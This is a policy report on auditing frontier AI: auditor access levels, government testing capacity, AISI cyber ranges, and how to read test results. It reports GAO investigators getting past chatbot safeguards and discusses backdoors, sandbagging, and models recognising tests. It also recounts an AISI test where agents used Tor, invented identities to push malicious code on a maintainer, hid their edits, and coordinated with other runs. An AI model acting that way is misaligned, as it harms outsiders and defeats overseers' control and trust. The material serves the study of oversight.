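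Secrecy is a harder problem because the most informative inspections also pose the greatest security risk. An inspector with white-box access to Tarn-3 could steal the weights or learn how Tarn trained it, and some inspectors would come from countries with competing companies. Biological weapons tests raise a similar difficulty. According to AISI, Canada's AI institute argues that evaluators should disclose their methods but withhold sensitive test data. But two rivals would struggle to agree on a test if neither would show the other its questions.

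Arms control offers partial solutions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can cover sensitive equipment during certain inspections if it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. For AI, inspectors could bring sealed tests to a secure room in the developer's own country and leave with only the scores. Both sides would have to trust the computer in the room, and the developer would need to prove that the model being tested was the one it actually used. Inspectors could also count chips, which is easier to accept because it reveals fewer secrets, but a chip count gives much less information about how dangerous a model is.

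### What governments and companies said in September

These disagreements became public at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common global standards to test models for misuse and loss of control. He also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman said governments accountable to their people should help shape the most important decisions.

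The United States refused to support a global regulator. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international bodies should share best practices to help countries build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

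The two American positions were more similar than they sounded. Amodei's common standards would not need a global regulator, and the network of institutes already produces the best practices Kratsios favours. They differ over whether anyone outside the United States should be able to require a test. Kratsios has a good point that governments cannot oversee technology they do not understand, but national expertise is of limited use to a country without the computers to run tests or the right to see a model before its release.

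Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington the next day. Before the summit, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). On 25 September, the US announced a channel for such incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it an AI dialogue in its statement.

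A notification channel relies on each side to report its own accidents, so it falls far short of inspection, but it may still be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty letting each inspect the other's missile sites until 1987. AI developers are unlikely to wait 24 years for governments to move from a notification channel to inspections.

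Britain plans to raise the issue when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised on 30 November to put AI at the top of the agenda and said he hoped for a global agreement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Unlike the network of institutes, the G20 includes China. But it has no inspectors, and it works by consensus, so the United States could block any plan for a global regulator.

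Britain might do better to seek something smaller. In 1989, the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force without negotiating a treaty. The task force assesses countries' defences against money laundering and publishes a list of those that fall short, which banks then treat with more caution. Trager and colleagues used it as one of their models. A similar group for AI could begin by reporting which governments have the legal power and the staff to test a frontier model, and it would not need access to any model's weights.

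## How much can an outside auditor see?

An auditor of Tarn-3, whether a government scientist or a foreign inspector, can judge only what she can see. People disagree about whether she can learn enough by questioning the model or also needs its weights and the company's records, and about whether the law should force Tarn to give her access. How much an auditor sees does not always depend on legal force. METR saw a great deal at OpenAI by invitation, while anyone with a subscription can question a public chatbot without asking its developer.

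### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its replies. As far as the public knew at the time, outside testers of the leading commercial models had mostly been limited to this black-box access. The paper adds a further category to the usual black-, grey- and white-box access. It calls this "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's code, training data, internal test results and other records. Three of the paper's 21 authors worked for Apollo Research, which tests models and would benefit from better access, but most were academics.

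| Access | What an auditor can do | What she might find at Tarn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions, try jailbreaks, reuse attacks that worked on other models | Harmful answers that a determined customer could get | Little that customers cannot already learn |
| Grey-box | Use partial inside information, such as the scores the model gives to possible next words, to guide her attacks | Weaknesses that unguided questions would take much longer to find | Clues that help a rival copy the model |
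| White-box | Calculate which changes would make the model fail, study its internal activity, retrain it | Backdoors, and abilities that safety training has hidden | The weights |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, data and internal test results | Inflated test scores, or a known fault that nobody fixed | Trade secrets |

Black-box testing is limited partly because an evaluator can try only a small share of possible inputs. If she asks Tarn-3 a thousand questions and gets no dangerous answer, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a thousand, and only for questions like hers. At ten million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would produce nearly 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Backdoors are even harder to find. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities, and an evaluator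 asking a thousand questions a second would need almost 32 years to try them all.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in the input or in the model's internal activity would change the result. She can use it to search for failures instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but Casper and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. They also report that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing white-box attacks on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

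Retraining can reveal information that a model has been trained to withhold. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by fine-tuning them (training them a little further) on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who did this to Tarn-3 would learn what a thief could get out of its weights. This matters in practice because 73 accounts can copy them.

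Studying a model's internal activity can sometimes give evidence that a fault is absent, which questioning the model rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the answers, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the two users, it cannot be adjusting its answers to their politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

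An auditor may need the company's records to understand even a simple score. Tarn-3 completed 31 of 100 intrusions, but if the solutions to half of them were in its training data, the score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new network. The auditor probably couldn't tell from the model's answers whether it had seen the solutions. She could also use records of Tarn's own tests to learn which dangers the company had already examined, and spend her time on the others.

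### How much querying can do

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. An auditor who can query the system sees how it behaves and can test it in situations that have not arisen yet. She can use the same method on models that work quite differently inside, and she creates fewer security risks than she would with deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

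Casper and colleagues are closer to this position than their paper's title suggests. They also consider querying useful, and they want deeper access for audits that need more scrutiny. Google went further when it lobbied the EU in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, though it is more plausible for source code than for weights, because the code used to train a model reveals little about what the model learned.

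White-box findings can also mislead. An auditor might make Tarn-3 fail by altering its internal activity in a way that no customer's question could. Such a failure would be a useful warning about a hidden weakness but poor evidence of danger to the public, and a reader could easily mistake the first for the second.

Later evidence supports giving auditors access to more than a model's final answers, though not always to its weights. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Testers who counted only successes could easily credit a model with skill it did not use, so they need a record of what the model did and preferably its reasoning too. METR's investigation at OpenAI, which relied on transcripts, supports the same conclusion.

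Developers have sometimes given governments much more access than customers get, without a legal order to do so. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025, in which AISI and CAISI tested the companies' safeguards and helped strengthen them. AISI had already highlighted the "deep system access" that developers provided. The EU has given itself a legal right to similar access but has not announced a test that uses it, so nobody can yet say whether legally required access produces better evidence.

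*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that evaluators do not agree on how much access is sufficient. It adds that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator.

### The security cost of deeper access

Every person who can reach a model's weights is another possible leak. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal precautions.

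The technical option is to keep the weights on Tarn's servers and let the auditor run her own programs on them remotely. She could develop her tests on a mock model that Tarn had given her in full, then submit them to run on the real one. A small sample of the weights may be harmless to release, but certain measurements of the model's internal activity could let a skilled person reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet designed a system that is flexible, comprehensive and secure enough.

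The physical precaution is a secure room at the developer's premises, which gives the auditor more freedom but requires travel. The legal precautions come from financial auditing, where auditors face penalties for breaking confidentiality or hiding a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk to about what employees already pose. They suggest employees may even pose a greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

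That comparison is less reassuring if the companies' existing security is poor. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October 2026 that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, one carefully supervised auditor adds little to the risk of theft, but a remote connection that a foreign intelligence service could break into might add a lot. A developer with weak security has a fair reason to prefer the secure room, but a much weaker reason to refuse an audit, since an auditor might find the same security flaws that a thief would use.

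### Four chatbots and twelve hours

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok once each without telling their developers. Its report, dated 16 October, became public on 18 November. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving mass casualties and two to one involving economic harm, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

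All four chatbots activated safeguards, such as refusing requests or removing information, but investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They checked the results with outside experts and judged the plans largely viable. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which results.

These tests are a strong argument for black-box auditing. GAO needed no agreement with the companies and no special version of a model, and it examined the products that the public was using. The developers did not know about the tests, so they could not prepare for them. The tests also show that an auditor can find a serious failure in a company's safeguards without access to the model's weights.

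They give a much poorer idea of how often such failures happen. A failure in a single attempt is statistically compatible with a chatbot that fails every time and with one that fails only once in 40 attempts. Anthropic said that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the platforms, and GAO agreed.

The tests also lacked a control group. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own knowledge and research. This matters because a trained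 investigator may know better than a novice which questions to ask and which answers to ignore.

Most of these limits come from GAO's design, and a bigger black-box test could have avoided them. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests from November and December 2025 that compared products. Across all the chatbots, about 75% of responses gave practical help. Perplexity gave it in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If the tests also had a control group, a tester could begin to estimate how much difference a chatbot makes.

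With only black-box access, GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error had led two companies to delete parts of its investigators' chat histories. With the companies' logs, it might have found out in minutes. It also could not see whether staff had noticed the conversations, whether the companies already knew about the weaknesses, or what the models could have done without any safeguards.

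GAO's secrecy limited what the companies could do in response. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reason not to publish its prompts, but sharing them privately with the developers would carry less risk. GAO seems to have shared a good deal with OpenAI, which reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company verified that result.

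### When Washington decides who tests first

GAO did not need anyone's consent to test public products. But AISI's most useful work depends on getting access to models before release, and in September 2026 it learned how many people could block that access.

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

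Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US officials had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and because this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

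It is not certain that this request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. Politico, reporting more than three weeks after the launch, said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and Anthropic declined to comment. Butcher states more firmly that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict the model. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two days after Mythos 5.1. Either American officials had finished with Astra in time, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

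Despite the request, AISI could still question any public model as a customer would and download open-weight models, which the American review leaves out. It stood to lose time with models before release and, probably, access to versions with fewer safeguards, which are the main advantages of having a government institute do the testing.

Washington reversed the policy within three weeks. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October and credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, who confirmed the reversal in a speech the next day. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

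A British law giving AISI a right of access would not have solved this problem by itself. Anthropic could have faced a British order to share Mythos 5.1 and an American request to withhold it, and the American government was the one that could impose export controls. A legal right would at least have made the gap in AISI's access visible. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 an MP asked which developers had given AISI their latest models before release, and Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models it was testing. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from press reports and a letter to a committee. If AISI published a list of the models it had received, and when, readers would not have to guess.

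### What falls outside the testing window

Access also has a time limit. Trump's June order allows companies to share their models with the government at most 30 days ahead. Before he signed it, The Information had reported that they would share them up to 90 days ahead.

An auditor can easily use up 30 days on preparation. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning usually depends on settings that the developer's engineers chose after weeks or months of trials. If Tarn hands over the weights without its code and settings, an auditor might spend the whole month rediscovering the settings. She might learn more from a week working with Tarn's engineers.

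Computing power also limits what an auditor can see. In July 2026, AISI warned that cheaper tests could understate a model's cyber abilities and that the most informative tests might be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or a small budget. Even an auditor with every kind of access could miss an ability because she could not afford to run the model for long enough.

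AI products often change before an audit's results are published. GAO published its report about half a year after its tests. Google replied that the tests involved earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology. Even if both statements are true, the weaknesses may remain. GAO would need to test again to find out, and an auditor with continuing access could do so after every important change.

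An examination timed to a product launch would not cover a model that stays inside the company, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. AISI has begun to look at one part of this problem. In July 2026 it published early lessons from "red-teaming" frontier AI companies' internal monitors, or attacking the monitors to find their weaknesses. Better monitors could help a company catch a dangerous agent, but an outsider can't learn from these tests which models staff are using or what permissions those models have.

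Auditors often lack information about training too, as METR did at OpenAI. Without it, an auditor may confirm that a developer has blocked one kind of bad behaviour but not that the developer has removed the cause. Casper and colleagues argue that training records would also show whether managers knowingly took a risk, which matters if a regulator or court later has to decide whether they were careless.

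### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to close these gaps is to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies. Dario Amodei proposed this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could follow a model from training through internal use and release. Early mistakes were corrected during METR's return visits to OpenAI, which suggests that an evaluator who was there every week might catch more of them. However, regular contact could also make the evaluator friendly with the people they were supposed to examine.

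The value of the pledges depends on terms that a company can still set itself. An evaluator in the office who cannot open the logs may see less than one working remotely with full access. Tarn would need to specify which models and records the evaluator could examine, whether she could speak to staff alone, and who could end her placement. She would also need permission to tell someone outside the company if Tarn denied her access.

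Hiring the external auditors that the White House accord calls for might not fulfil the September pledges, because those auditors could work from their own offices and visit only occasionally. Neither the accord nor the pledges give outsiders a legal right to stay.

### An experiment with paired audits

Researchers could test how much deeper access helps by giving several teams the same model but different levels of access. Tarn, or preferably a neutral laboratory, would first plant faults in copies of Tarn-3, such as backdoors, hidden abilities and test answers added to the training data. The organisers would know which faults had been planted, so they could count the faults each team found and its false alarms.

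If the white-box teams were also more skilled or had a bigger budget, their better results would be weak evidence that access helped. To make the comparison fair, the organisers could assign teams to access levels at random and give each the same time and money. They should also include copies without planted faults, because otherwise a team could find every planted backdoor by reporting one in every model.

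If the black-box teams found 8 of 20 planted faults and the white-box teams found 14, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 29 points. Twenty faults would therefore barely be enough to detect even an effect this large. More faults and more teams would also show which kinds of fault each level of access reveals. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the organisers could add older models whose weaknesses have since become public, provided the teams did not already know about them.

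The result might differ by task. If black-box teams found almost as many jailbreaks as teams with more access but missed most backdoors, a regulator could leave routine tests of safeguards to outsiders with ordinary accounts and demand the weights only when it suspected tampering. If training records helped more than the weights did, developers could give auditors much of the benefit by sharing those records, with less risk of the weights leaking.

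A different comparison could test whether auditors need legal powers to get access. AISI and the EU's AI Office could each request access to the same model, AISI by agreement and the AI Office under the AI Act, and publish what they received, how long it took and what the developer withheld. If AISI regularly got as much as the AI Office, voluntary access would seem sufficient for developers that want to cooperate. The results would be weaker evidence about developers that do not, because those with something to hide would be the least likely to take part unless the law required it.

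## Can public bodies test as fast as the models improve?

Even with full access to Tarn-3, an examiner needs tests hard enough to show what the model can do, and enough people and computers to run them before the model is released. Optimists think governments can keep up if they spend more and automate some of the work. Pessimists expect a public body's tests to be out of date by the time they are ready. Much of the best evidence comes from AISI, which has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023.

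### Money, staff and computing power

AISI has far more resources than CAISI. The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Other researchers also use those facilities, so their total value is a poor guide to how much computing AISI can use. DSIT, the department that houses AISI, gives the same staff figure in its annual report (2026) and says that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

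CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times.

The figures differ mainly because of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI can spend over two years. Transformer adds half of it to CAISI's annual budget, and the Associated Press leaves it out. The two outlets may also have started from different figures for AISI. The British government's 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money is part of an AI settlement that Highways Magazine says runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so it averages £60 million a year. The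 table converts pounds at the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

| AISI, per year | CAISI, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($89 million) | $15 million, with the loan | 5.9 |
| £60 million ($80 million) | $10 million, without the loan | 8.0 |
| £66 million ($89 million) | $10 million, without the loan | 8.9 |

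The lower ratio describes what CAISI can spend this year, and the higher ones what it can count on once the loan runs out.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI's technical team is nearly three times the size of the AI Office's unit for the most capable models, but it is well short of the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues expect a public body to need.

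Pay makes it hard to close that gap. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April the administration removed one after only days in the job, his replacement resigned a few months later, and by early November the head of NIST was also filling the role.

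A small team can still find serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. When CAISI's testers combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent, they could take over a session about half the time. But Transformer notes that the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Funding may explain the difference, or CAISI may have reported its findings only in private.

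### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI measures progress partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An AI agent starts somewhere on the network with a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and works on its own until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

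That second range remained unsolved for only a few more weeks. By May, AISI had tested a later snapshot of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anthropic had given AISI the snapshot without releasing a new model in between.

Neither range had anyone defending it, so AISI spent five months building a harder one called "Zero Energy". SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, network managers and researchers. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planned route for the attacker to discover, so a model has to find its own way to take control of the research systems.

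AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a model that could complete the test may have been on the market before AISI finished building the test.

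Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to be careful with the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A router error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start.

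These faults make Zero Energy a poor guide to how often a model could break into a well-defended company. It is better evidence of how quickly the models changed, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Even with five months and expert help, AISI ran its hardest test with the router error in it, and a tester in more of a hurry would probably make more mistakes.

### What five months of building costs

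AISI also has a large set of narrower hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. AISI uses a model's results to estimate the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. METR's separate figures for software tasks imply a doubling time of about four months.

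If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every *d* months, then by the time a test that takes *b* months to build is ready, models will handle tasks 2^(b/d) times as long as when the work began. For a five-month build and a four-month doubling time, that factor is 2^1.25, or about 2.4. It falls to 2.1 with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, and to 1.5 with the older figure of eight months.

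A test designed only for the models available at its launch will not last. To last a further year, Zero Energy would have needed to stay ahead of the models for 17 months, during which the length of tasks they could complete would grow about 19-fold. AISI estimated in 2026 that, with a generous budget, the best models could complete tasks that take an expert 14 hours. Nineteen times that is 266 hours, or more than six working weeks. AISI would have to design tasks of that length and, ideally, pay several experts to attempt each one to measure its difficulty.

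AISI's existing tasks are much shorter. The longest takes about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer measure how far its abilities exceeded them. The trend line is also uncertain because AISI fitted it to a small number of models, and AISI warns against treating it as a forecast. Task length captures only part of what makes a network hard to attack, so the figure of 2.4 shows the scale of the problem but cannot predict when a model will complete a particular range.

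Running a finished test costs little compared with building one. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, and AISI could easily fit them into the four weeks before a launch. The scarce resource is the time of people who can design a network that is still hard enough to test the latest models.

Cyber tests are also among the easiest to speed up, because a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked. A biological trial with 200 novices, which a standard on weapons might require, depends on people learning and doing laboratory work, so a bigger computing budget would not shorten it.

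### What a clean result proves

A test that a model does not fail is harder to interpret than one it does. Imagine that AISI makes 300 attempts to get Tarn-3 to help with an attack on a hospital, and the safeguards hold every time. If the chance of failure on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

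(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 attempts without a failure, AISI could be 95% confident only that Tarn-3 fails less than 1% of the time. The next table adds the cost of these attempts if each were as long as a typical Zero Energy run.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
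| 12 | 22% | $2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | $50 million |

The last row would cost more than half of AISI's annual budget, or five years of CAISI's regular funding, to answer one question about one model. A simple chatbot prompt costs far less than a long agent run, so rates like this are affordable for some tests.

The same formula also gives a lower bound on a success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there is very probably above 78%. A few runs are enough to show that a model can do something, but it takes an enormous number to show that it almost never will.

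Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is often untrue. If AISI ran Tarn-3 30 times on each of ten networks, and the outcome depended mostly on the network, the 300 results would be worth little more than ten independent ones. The failure rate could then be as high as about 26%, instead of 1%. Repetition also cannot remove a shared mistake. All 23 successful Zero Energy runs began with the same router error, so another thousand like them would not show how the models would do without it.

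The formula also covers only situations like those in the test. Real attackers try things until something works and then tell other people, so their requests are not a random sample. Zero Energy had no cloud services, real users or old, half-forgotten machines, which an attacker would expect to find in a large company. A failure rate measured on one kind of network may be much too high or too low for another, and repeating the test will not show which.

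### Weak elicitation

A model may also fail a test because the tester did not bring out its full ability. The easiest cause to measure is the limit on how much work the model can do, usually counted in tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. AISI's standard limit was 2.5 million tokens per task, partly to keep results comparable over the years. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the limit was raised to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14.

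A public body that had run only the cheaper test would have understated these models' abilities by a factor of seven. Likewise, no model finished the range The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported it as unbeaten.

The token budget also affects the measured pace of improvement. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the four-month doubling time shrank in proportion, it would be two and a half months, and measured capability would quadruple in the five months it might take to build a test.

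As models improve, a public body needs more computing power each year to test them as thoroughly. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. An hour's work takes millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. But on a set of medical questions, every model's score stopped rising within its usual token budget, probably because the model had no way to check its answers as it went along.

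More mundane problems, such as refusals and faulty tools, can also make a capable model look weak. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts that found both. Such problems are slow to find because many of the transcripts run to dozens of pages.

### Models that recognise a test

More tokens will not help if a model behaves differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. The agent had enough information to change its behaviour, though this did not show that it did so.

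A model might be more cautious in tests than elsewhere without any plan to deceive, if its training rewarded caution in situations that looked like safety tests. It might also hide an ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the 3/n bound would apply only to behavior in tests, and even 300,000 clean runs could not rule out a much higher failure rate when customers use the model.

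A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. An agent that takes a network for a game may attack it without the restraint it would show on a real one. Testers can try to remove the clues, run the same task with and without signs of a test, and compare the results with the model's behavior in ordinary use. AISI has also run an exercise comparing ten ways of detecting sandbagging. But each precaution takes time, and a more capable model may need fewer clues to recognize a test.

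### When a test reaches the outside world

To find out the most a model can do, testers want to remove its filters, give it real tools and let it use the internet. Those conditions also make the test more dangerous, as AISI learned from one of its own evaluations in July 2026.

AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. It turned off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across ten of the runs.

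Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run.

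AISI's own choices contributed. In some runs, a badly written task led the agent to treat going beyond the rules as the only way to succeed. AISI had not forbidden the agents to use the internet against outsiders, and it did not monitor the runs as they happened. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. This is the clearest case of a public tester falling behind, because AISI's safety precautions were out of date as well as its tests.

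The episode also shows how easily runs can stop being independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these, so it would have been wrong to treat the 122 runs as separate trials.

AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Testing a model before release carries a particular risk because the public version has filters and company monitoring, while the version a government tests may have neither. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test earlier that month, and Anthropic had reported incidents of its own. AISI asked METR for an independent review and was still settling the review's scope when it published the report.

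It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This was safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access, and an agent without a connection may more easily guess that it is being tested. Testers will have to keep choosing between realistic tests and contained ones, and realistic tests will become riskier as models get stronger.

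### Whether testers can catch up

Optimists reply that a test can be useful even if models soon beat it. On the day AISI announced the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The warning came while the abilities in question were still mostly behind one company's safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can run without safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Defenders may therefore have several months to act on a result. But the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, and it is now about as long as AISI took to build Zero Energy.

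Automation could shorten the time it takes to build tests. AI models could help design new networks or vary old ones. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will reuse the existing range, with better isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. AISI also publishes much of its testing software, including a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and another that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

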